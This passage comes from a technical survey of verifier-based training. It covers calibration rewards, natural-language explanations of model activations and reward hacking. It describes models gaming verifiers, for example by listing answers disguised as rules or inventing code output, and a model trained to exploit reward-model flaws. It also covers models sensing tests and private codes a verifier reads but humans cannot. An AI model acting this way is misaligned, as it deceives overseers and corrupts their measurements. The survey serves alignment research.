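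The first term on the right-hand side does not depend on s, and the second is zero only when s = p. The best policy is therefore to state the true probability. Here is an example with p = 0.7, which also shows what happens if the penalty is the plain distance |s − v|:

| Stated confidence | Squared penalty if right | Squared penalty if wrong | Expected squared penalty | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
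| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If training penalizes the absolute difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, a model that is 70% sure minimizes its expected penalty by claiming certainty. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses this kind of penalty to train its proof scores, so those scores are better read as best guesses than as probabilities.

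The squared penalty is not enough by itself, because a model can avoid it entirely by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. A method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) therefore adds the ordinary reward for a right answer:

reward = v − (s − v)²

If the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model now does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability that it is right.

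Confidence that is accurate on average may still not help a reader decide which claims to trust. If a model gives every claim a confidence of 0.7 and 70% of them are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the right claims from the wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* makes this argument and proposes a reward based on rank. The training program pools answers to several questions, sorts them by stated confidence, and gives each a weight, which is added to the model's reward if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong. With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. In experiments, this gave a better balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors than RLCR did. The drawback is that the reward depends only on the order of the confidences, so an answer with a stated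 confidence of 0.9 need not have a 90% chance of being right.

A long answer needs a separate confidence level for each part. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model state its confidence in every claim and uses these numbers to filter the final answer. Luo and colleagues instead trained models to label each step of their reasoning. They ran VeriScore on every step and marked it "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims had support, and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrote each final answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average VeriScore result from 67.8% to 79.8%. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers, which taught them to produce both themselves.

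The average F1 rose from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, more than with either factuality reward. Models trained to abstain scored far lower, at 30.2 and 24.2, because they withheld whole answers instead of dropping the doubtful parts. These scores measure the final answers, not the accuracy of the reliability labels. Some of the gain may come from imitating answers that GPT-5 had cleaned up.

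## Explanations of a model's own internals, checked against those internals

A web search can check a model's claims about the world, but not its claims about itself, such as that it chose an answer because of a hint in the question. Researchers have tried two ways to check such claims. One is to test whether a description of a hidden state contains enough information to rebuild that state. The other is to change the stated cause and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Rebuilding the state needs no labels and has already helped in audits of commercial models, but it misses many false details. Changing the cause exposes false claims directly, but so far researchers have used it in training only with narrow questions fixed in advance.

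### From a hidden state to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one in which the input is a hidden state and the code is English text. Most of the work took place at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The method has four steps:

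1. The model under study, or target, reads some text, and a program saves its hidden state h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A copy of the target, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and outputs an estimate ĥ of the hidden state.
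4. The verbalizer's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so descriptions that lead to a closer match become more probable. Ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

The target itself does not change. The reconstructor is a learned verifier, and an unusual one, because it trains alongside the model it judges.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if ĥ is no better than always guessing the average hidden state and 1 if it matches the actual hidden state exactly. The Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

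The reward doesn't require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. This fine-tuning alone brought the measure to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of the summaries. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

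### Uses in model audits

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote in it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The auditors therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

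In another case, the auditors rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, as did a separate method that traces which internal features affect an output.

The descriptions also contained signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's own text never mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. The share of flagged transcripts rose when they pushed the hidden states towards "this is a test" and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

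*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that these changes don't show that the model believed it was being tested. A hidden state that encoded only that a prompt looked artificial would respond in the same way.

In a final test, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model's developers had secretly trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models used in training. Agents that could read the descriptions sometimes found the cause without access to the training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools.

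### False details

The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They advise readers to look for themes and to confirm important findings by other means.

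Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, which gave some reason to expect that training would reduce false claims. But the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reached a more pessimistic result with open models. In four verbalizers that Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. When they repeated the training on three models, an index that combined such claims with writing faults rose as the reconstruction improved. The percentages may overstate the problem, because a correct description of what the model was about to write might also have no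 support in the preceding text. But this doesn't account for the contradictions, such as a description that gave three other names for a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell in the text.

The same descriptions were still useful. Another model could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time using only the released versions' descriptions. A description can evidently identify a passage even when most of its details are wrong.

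Lek and colleagues also show that a description can add true information without earning any reward. Suppose h is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says "left or right". This rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, as is the average of all four. The reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't change, and the description earns nothing. Their alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of h and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise, which "left or right" does. This version kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but its reward still doesn't depend on whether the claims are true.

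### The flip test

The reward depends on a description only through ĥ. If a description names the wrong king of a Korean dynasty, and the right name would have produced the same ĥ, both versions get the same reward, so training does not favor the correct one.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how often this happens by changing one claim at a time. The reconstruction score of a description is

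r(z) = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos measures how closely two vectors agree in direction and floor is its average for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. If z′ is the same description with one claim replaced by a false alternative, the drop is

Δ = r(z) − r(z′).

Dingeto calls the claim grounded if Δ exceeds a small threshold, usually 0.05. This shows only that the reconstruction depends on the wording, so a grounded claim can still be false.

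For example, a small network was trained on made-up stories. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The program saved the network's hidden state after the story mentioned the forest and compass but before it mentioned the juggling and bead. The resulting description scored 0.94, although it got only Mia's name right.

| Stated in the description | True value | Drop when changed | Result |
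|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, not grounded |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 | False, grounded |
| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 | False, not grounded |

The shell example shows how a false claim goes unpenalized. The market, mirror and painting examples are stranger, because the false words help the reconstructor.

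Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims from the verbalizer Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions had an average score of 0.84, but only about 2% of the claims were grounded. That share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with 0.10.

This is a lower bound. In a control, a related reconstruction-based method detected a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. Repetition may be one reason, since changing one mention of a rabbit has little effect if the description mentions rabbits four more times. One language model often rewrote surrounding text when making the edits, which inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold. Dingeto switched to a model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

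Most of the missing details were probably never in the hidden state. Probes recovered the general topic of the text about three times as well as they recovered specific facts. An honest description would leave such details out, but leaving them out earns no extra reward.

### Private codes

The false but useful words in Mia's story are what Dingeto calls private codes, wording that helps the reconstructor because the two networks trained together and not because of its ordinary meaning. The target had not yet processed the text about Mia's later activity, so the word "paint" can't describe that activity and must have given the reconstructor other information.

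Such codes appeared in all five runs with synthetic data, which covered two kinds of story. In these runs, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points, depending on the fact.

To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with a separately trained one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the kinds of fact that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The verbalizer had fitted its language to the original reconstructor. The new one was not simply worse, since true claims remained grounded.

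Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude versions and found little evidence of them. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstruction. But a private code that depends on meaning rather than wording could survive both changes. If a description uses "mirror" to mean a compass, a French translation will use "miroir" the same way. Swapping in a different reconstructor would be a better test. Still, codes in a small network trained on template stories don't show that a Claude verbalizer has them.

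Rewarding the verbalizer directly for grounded claims did not work either. The verbalizer's reward rose because it rearranged its sentences, but the share of grounded claims in an independent test stayed the same.

### RECAP: training the target model

Dingeto's remedy changes the target instead. RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors, adds small linear heads that must predict chosen facts from the target's hidden states. The loss is

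L = L_LM + w · L_heads

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss and w sets the weight of the heads. For Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model, the chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens and which of them, if any, stood eight tokens back. A program can read these facts off the text.

Like the consistency head, RECAP trains hidden states to encode labels, but Dingeto judged the result with new probes fitted after training, not with the heads themselves. This mattered with 512 words, where one version of the heads reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes found nothing. Giving more weight to the rare positive cases fixed the problem.

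On the synthetic stories, new verbalizers trained on RECAP models described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. The results on Pythia-160M were weaker. AUC in the table is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Pythia-160M | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
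|---|---|---|
| New probe detects a chosen word (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Stated words that are true | 0.06 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Chosen words present that the verbalizer states | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Probe ranks true claims above false ones (AUC) | 0.823 | 0.965 |

For 64 words, the model's loss was 0.010 nats per token higher, an increase too small to distinguish from zero, which corresponds to about 1% higher perplexity. (A nat is the unit of the loss when it uses natural logarithms.) For 512 words, the loss was 0.14 to 0.20 nats per token higher, which corresponds to 15–22% higher perplexity.

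Even with RECAP, only 44% of the words the verbalizer stated on the larger model were true, while 78% were grounded at the lowest threshold, so at least a third were both grounded and false. Stronger verbalizers and reconstructors narrowed the gap but did not close it. The probe is more reliable than the verbalizer, and Dingeto recommends using it to check the verbalizer's output. When an adversary replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP.

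The guarantee is narrow, since RECAP gave the probe no advantage on common words just outside the chosen 64. When Dingeto continued training without the heads, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, though applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it. No one has tested the method on a large model. A stored fact also may not influence the model's behaviour, since replacing the hidden state barely changed that behaviour.

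A more basic difficulty is that RECAP needs labels from outside the model. It is easy to label whether a word appeared in the last 64 tokens, but anyone can check that by reading the text. An auditor would rather know what the model predicts or which clue it relied on. There are no external labels for those questions, but experiments on the model can answer some of them.

### Labels from interventions

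In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on a model and then trained a copy of it to predict the results. In the simplest experiment, the original model answers a multiple-choice question with the line "Hint: A" attached. A program then removes the hint and runs the model again. The result determines the correct explanation, which is either that the output would change, for example from A to B, or that it would stay at A. The copy is given the question and the hint, and learns to write this explanation without a second run.

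In another experiment, the program replaces a hidden state while the target completes "Paris is the capital of". It inserts the hidden state from the matching position in "Rome is the capital of" and records whether the answer changes and to what. The copy receives the sentence, the position and the inserted vector.

The scores below are for predicting both parts of the result correctly, with Qwen3-8B as the target.

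| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Replacing a hidden state | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Models evidently need this training. Without it, the model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the answer changed in about half of all cases.

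Li and colleagues attribute the copy's lead over Llama to privileged access, meaning a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. A trained Llama also explained Llama better than a trained Qwen did, by 63.8% to 56.7% on hints, so the copy's lead is not just due to Qwen being the better model. But when they withheld the inserted vector, the copy's score on replaced hidden states fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, so most of its success came from the sentence and the position, perhaps combined with an ability to predict how Qwen tends to answer.

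In a third task, Li and colleagues tested whether the copy, trained to describe individual features, could also describe whole hidden states, which it had not seen in training. A feature is a direction in the hidden states that responds to a recognisable kind of text, such as city names. They scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the vector would be active. The copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100, compared with 38.9 for reusing the description of the most similar training feature and 21.1 for a trained Qwen3-8B. The older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, so the advantage seems to come from having similar hidden states rather than from being the same model.

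Each target model stayed fixed while a copy learned to explain it. Training made the copy a slightly different model, so strictly speaking, none of these models explained itself.

### When the model changes but the labels do not

Training a model to explain its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, so labels based on the original model may become false. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the label is that the hint changes the answer. If the model stops following the hint during training and answers B both times, that label is false for the trained model.

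Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that models often explain their new behaviour anyway. Their training loss is

L = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL(original model ‖ current model)

where q is the question about the hint and e is the label from the original model, and both terms are averages over the training data. The KL term penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary questions. With λ = 1, Qwen3-8B still changed somewhat, which made it possible to compare its explanations with both the old and the new behaviour.

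When the model's old and new behaviours called for different explanations, it described the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts with and without a framing instruction, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. Without the KL term, its behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The result for hints also held in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

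To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the changed model's behaviour. This copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% when the changed model explained itself.

They also inserted hidden states from one question into another. Insertions that strongly affected the model's answer tended to affect its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the KL term and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the explanation draws on some of the same computation as the answer. Plausibly, the model uses its current weights to work out what it would say without the hint, then reports the result. It would then describe its current behaviour even if the labels were somewhat out of date.

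It is less clear how out of date the labels can be. When Guo and colleagues relabelled the data at every step and made a fixed share of the labels wrong, the effect appeared if at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60%. But it survived when all the labels came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. The model's accuracy about itself did fall, from 88% to 69%. Random errors may do more harm than another model's systematic ones, but the relabelling experiment also used a learning rate five times as high. Guo and colleagues report that higher learning rates made the effect larger even as the model moved further from its labels, which their account does not explain.

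The skill carried over to new behaviour, which is the most useful finding for developers. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense questions, such as which label a fictitious scheme assigns to a "sorvian crystal", while training its explanations only on real questions. The model then explained its behaviour correctly 90.5% of the time on the nonsense questions, and 79.8% of the time on new ones whose answers it had never learned. A model trained without the nonsense questions explained this behaviour no better than chance. The explanations also changed to match the model's behaviour when other training data, such as unusually warm replies, shifted it.

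All of these results come from a single question template. The question names the possible cause, so the user must already suspect the hint, and each model learned about only one type of cue. The method also needs behaviour that varies, because a model that refuses nearly every harmful request, whatever the user's role, can score well by always saying that a different role would not change its response. Neither study tested whether this training makes the reasons a model gives alongside an ordinary answer more faithful.

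### Rebuilding the state or changing the cause

Šekrst and Geld say that one check tests whether a description identifies a state, while the other tests whether it explains the state. A description passes the reconstruction test if it picks out the right hidden state, even if it doesn't explain that state, just as coordinates can pick out a building without revealing what happens inside. In the terms used earlier, the description is sufficient for the reconstructor but need not be faithful.

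They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, which had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic researchers identified an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had not represented Texas, the answer would probably not have changed this way, so the experiment could have proved the explanation wrong.

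Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar experiments on their descriptions. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, the description at the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and added the difference to the model's own state. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme about a mouse. In another experiment, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included information that even ones were rewarded. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often.

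These results connect the descriptions to the model's behaviour, which a reconstruction score alone cannot do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that the added vector works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The rhyme experiment had mixed results, and replacing the hidden state outright with the rebuilt mouse version did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote.

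Training on interventions has a clear advantage over training on reconstruction, because a false prediction always counts against the model. With reconstruction, a false claim counts only if the reconstructor needs the words that make it. But someone has to choose the intervention, and open-ended descriptions can raise possibilities that nobody would have thought to test. For now, reconstruction is better suited to finding hypotheses than to confirming them. For example, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user for a Russian, and it was a search of the training data that confirmed this.

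Interventions can miss causes too. Suppose a model has learned that the answer to a question is A, and the prompt also contains the hint "A". Removing the hint doesn't change the answer, so the correct label is that the answer would stay the same. That label describes the behaviour accurately, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on what it had learned, the hint or both when it first answered.

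## How models game a verifier or overfit to it

Every training method described so far raises a score that a verifier helps to compute. That score can rise while the claims and explanations stay the same or get worse. At least four failures can cause this, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdict errors | A test server times out on some correct programs | Judge the same answers again and see whether the errors move |
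| Gaming | A model lists the expected answers instead of finding the rule behind them | Change details that should not matter, such as names, and judge again |
| Overfitting to one verifier | A model picks up phrases that one judge happens to credit | Switch to an equally good verifier that had no part in training |
| Wrong reward shape | A model pads its explanation with true but needless facts | Correct every verdict and see whether padding still pays |

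Gaming and overfitting are hard to tell apart because a phrase that fools one judge may also fool others. Switching between two judges will not reveal a weakness they share.

### Random errors mostly slow training down

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes verifiers whose errors depend only on whether a claim is right. These errors shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong claims from 1 to J, the true-acceptance rate minus the false-acceptance rate.

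If a verifier accepts 80% of right claims and 10% of wrong ones, the gap between the two rates, J, is 0.7. Group relative policy optimization divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, σ, so the gap in advantage between right and wrong claims is J/σ. When half the claims are wrong, this gap is about 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier.

Let p be the share of wrong claims and η the learning rate. In Rad and colleagues' model, p changes at the rate

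dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Wrong claims disappear if J is positive and take over if it is negative. As long as J stays positive, random errors affect how fast the model learns but not the end result. In experiments with artificial noise on Python tasks, accuracy likewise rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

In the same model, when several lines of reasoning lead to right answers, training converges on the one that was most common at the start. An outcome-only reward counts any route to a right answer as good, so a shortcut that starts out more common than sound reasoning should replace it, even if the verifier is perfect.

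Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how verifier noise affects the training of Qwen3-8B on programming problems. In their main test, they reversed every verdict in some groups of answers. This turns each advantage A into −A, so at a reversal rate of f the average advantage is (1 − 2f)A, which keeps the sign of A as long as f is below one half. With reversal rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within one point of the 89.0 reached without noise, and at 30% it was about two points lower. At 40% it dropped substantially. The estimates are rough, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of nearly three points.

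Verdicts from language models were less predictable. When a 30-billion-parameter model judged whether each program would pass its tests, the best score was 87.1, compared with 90.0 when the tests were run. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 70.4. The judges differed in both the number and the pattern of their errors, so either could explain the gap in scores. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once.

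### Errors that a model can seek out

Random verifier errors favor no kind of answer over another, but a systematic error gives one kind a lasting advantage. Suppose 99% of a model's answers are honest and the verifier accepts 90% of those, while the other 1% use a trick that the verifier always accepts. In a simplified picture of training, each step multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(acceptance rate), then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.

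Rescaling does not change the ratio of tricks to honest answers, which grows by a factor of e^(1 − 0.9), or about 1.105, at every step. It starts at 1/99 and reaches 1 when

e^(0.1 · n) = 99, so n = 10 · ln 99 ≈ 46

| Step | Share using the trick | Share the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90.1% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 90.7% |
| 46 | 50.1% | 95.0% |
| 92 | 99.0% | 99.9% |

A developer who watches only the acceptance rate sees steady improvement throughout.

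Measuring J before training may give no warning either. Suppose 60% of answers are right, 39% are ordinary mistakes that the verifier always rejects, and 1% use the trick. The verifier accepts only one wrong answer in 40, so J is 0.875, which looks excellent. After five steps, 97% of answers are right, but most of the wrong ones use the trick, so J has fallen to 0.11. After about 41 steps, answers that use the trick are as common as right answers.

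*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) observed this kind of behaviour by planting errors in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate verifier, training raised the share of right answers from about 0.2 to 0.9.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
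| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The two keywords had different effects because "Certainly" simply came before ordinary working, while "python" led the models to write code and make up its output. To predict such differences, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages an accurate verifier would have given the answers that contained a trigger. Common triggers tended to cause collapse if this average was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative average usually faded away.

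Training went worse with a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer than with one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier made fewer false acceptances at the start. The one-sided verifier probably pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

This may explain part of a disagreement in the field. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which training is robust to false acceptances and any gaming comes from the base model, and another in which training amplifies gaming. The experiments with random noise fit the first account, and those with planted errors fit the second.

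### Listing answers instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that models gamed the verifier in a task where the output is itself an explanation. The model reads descriptions of several trains, is told which ones go east, and must write a rule that explains why, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks only whether the rule gives each train the right label. A model can therefore pass by listing the answers ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east" and so on) without explaining them. GPT-5 once disguised such a list as a rule that mentioned particular cars by name.

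To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties. The renaming breaks a list but not a real rule. The table covers the 250 hardest tasks.

| Model | Solved after renaming | Passed only before renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 task |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 tasks |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 tasks |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 tasks |
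| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 tasks |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 tasks |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 tasks |

The comparison between models does not establish Helff and colleagues' conclusion that these shortcuts are specific to models trained on verifiable rewards. Two of the Olmo 3 models were trained this way and took no shortcuts, GPT-5 nano alone produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts, and Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

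Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with the usual verifier and the other with a verifier that renamed the objects first. With the usual verifier, the ordinary score and the score after renaming rose together for about 250 steps. Then the ordinary score kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

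### The habits of one judge

For open-ended questions, developers often have a language model mark each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong model as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

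Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated how many of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of criteria on the untrained model's medical answers, but by the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was wrong. Quality fell on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. With the weak judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

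These results don't separate overfitting from gaming, because the panel was both stronger than GPT-4o-mini and independent of it. Dingeto tested overfitting more cleanly by replacing a reconstructor with a separately trained one, which exposed private codes. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much wrong credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, only implied the required point, or was roughly on the right topic. An independent judge may therefore miss much of what the training judge misses.

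### A perfect verifier with the wrong reward

Even a verifier that never errs can't prevent every failure. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studies a security policy that allows or blocks requests from an AI agent. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and whether the data include credentials such as passwords. The explanation of a decision is a set of features. It is sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the same decision whatever the others are, and minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient.

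For example, one rule blocks a request that sends credentials to an unknown website by email. The credentials, the destination and the tool are enough to explain the decision, so the user's role is unnecessary. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal explanation and score the model's answer without error. The model isn't given the policy, but it can query the policy on altered requests, called probes, and check whether a set of features is sufficient.

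The original reward was

R = 0.10 · answered + 0.05 · unforced + 0.25 · recall + 0.15 · precision + 0.25 · sufficient + 0.20 · exact − 0.01 · probes

where "unforced" means that the model committed to an answer by itself and "exact" means that the explanation is minimal. Within 25 training steps, the average reward rose by 0.012, but the share of exact explanations fell from 58% to 33%. The average number of surplus features rose from 0.5 to 2.0.

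Arunkumar and colleagues say that an extra feature earned more than it cost. This is true only when the model is unsure which features it needs. Suppose that it knows two necessary features and has doubts about a third, and that the decision has only one minimal explanation. Without probes, the possible rewards are:

| Explanation | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the necessary features | 1.00 | 1.00 |
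| Two necessary features and a needless one | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Two of three necessary features | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The exact explanation always received the highest reward. But omitting a necessary feature lowered the reward by 0.53, while including an unnecessary one lowered it by only 0.25, so including a feature raised the expected reward whenever it had more than a 32% chance of being necessary. The revised reward, which gives exactness a weight of 0.50 and penalizes unnecessary features, raises this threshold to about 49%.

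The revised reward stopped the padding in one run but did not make the model more accurate. On 64 new requests, exact explanations rose from 53% to 56%, a difference well within chance. The model also stopped probing the policy and spent all 30 of its turns checking whether sets of features were sufficient. In another run with the same revised reward, exact explanations fell to 6% and the score fell too, so that model had lost the skill instead of gaming the score.

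In a third run, the student had no signal to learn from. It already gave exact explanations 92% of the time at the start, and in all 21 steps its sampled answers to each question earned identical rewards, so every advantage was zero. These runs are very small, so they show that such failures can happen with a perfect verifier, but not how often they do.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale. Even with the strong judge, models that graded with the medical rubrics chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while the same models without the rubrics chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults.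 The rubrics had the opposite effect from the factuality rewards that made models say less, and a more accurate judge would not fix either problem.

### Whether to train on a detector of bad behaviour

A verifier can also judge behaviour, for instance by flagging signs of deception. Developers then have to decide whether to penalise flagged behaviour during training or keep the detector for a final test. mattmacdermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues for keeping it, from three premises:

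1. Nine out of ten training ideas produce a misaligned model, meaning one that does not pursue what its developers intend.
2. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.
3. Any misaligned model that fails the test has a close neighbour, with nearly the same weights, that is also misaligned but passes.

If developers penalise failing the test, the third premise suggests that training will just turn a misaligned model into a similar one that passes but is still misaligned, so the chance that the final model is aligned stays at about 10%. If they instead test each finished model and discard the failures, nine aligned and nine misaligned models out of 100 pass. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, and getting one takes five or six training runs on average.

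The post acknowledges that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. Commenters also questioned whether the training ideas would succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will then end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, because if no idea works, they will continue until a misaligned model passes. A long run of failures should therefore make them doubt the model that finally passes.

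A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Whether training moves a model to a passing neighbour depends on how the rest of the training objective treats the two, and not only on how close they are. The reply also points out that training on a test can change how many models are aligned in the first place:

odds after passing = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

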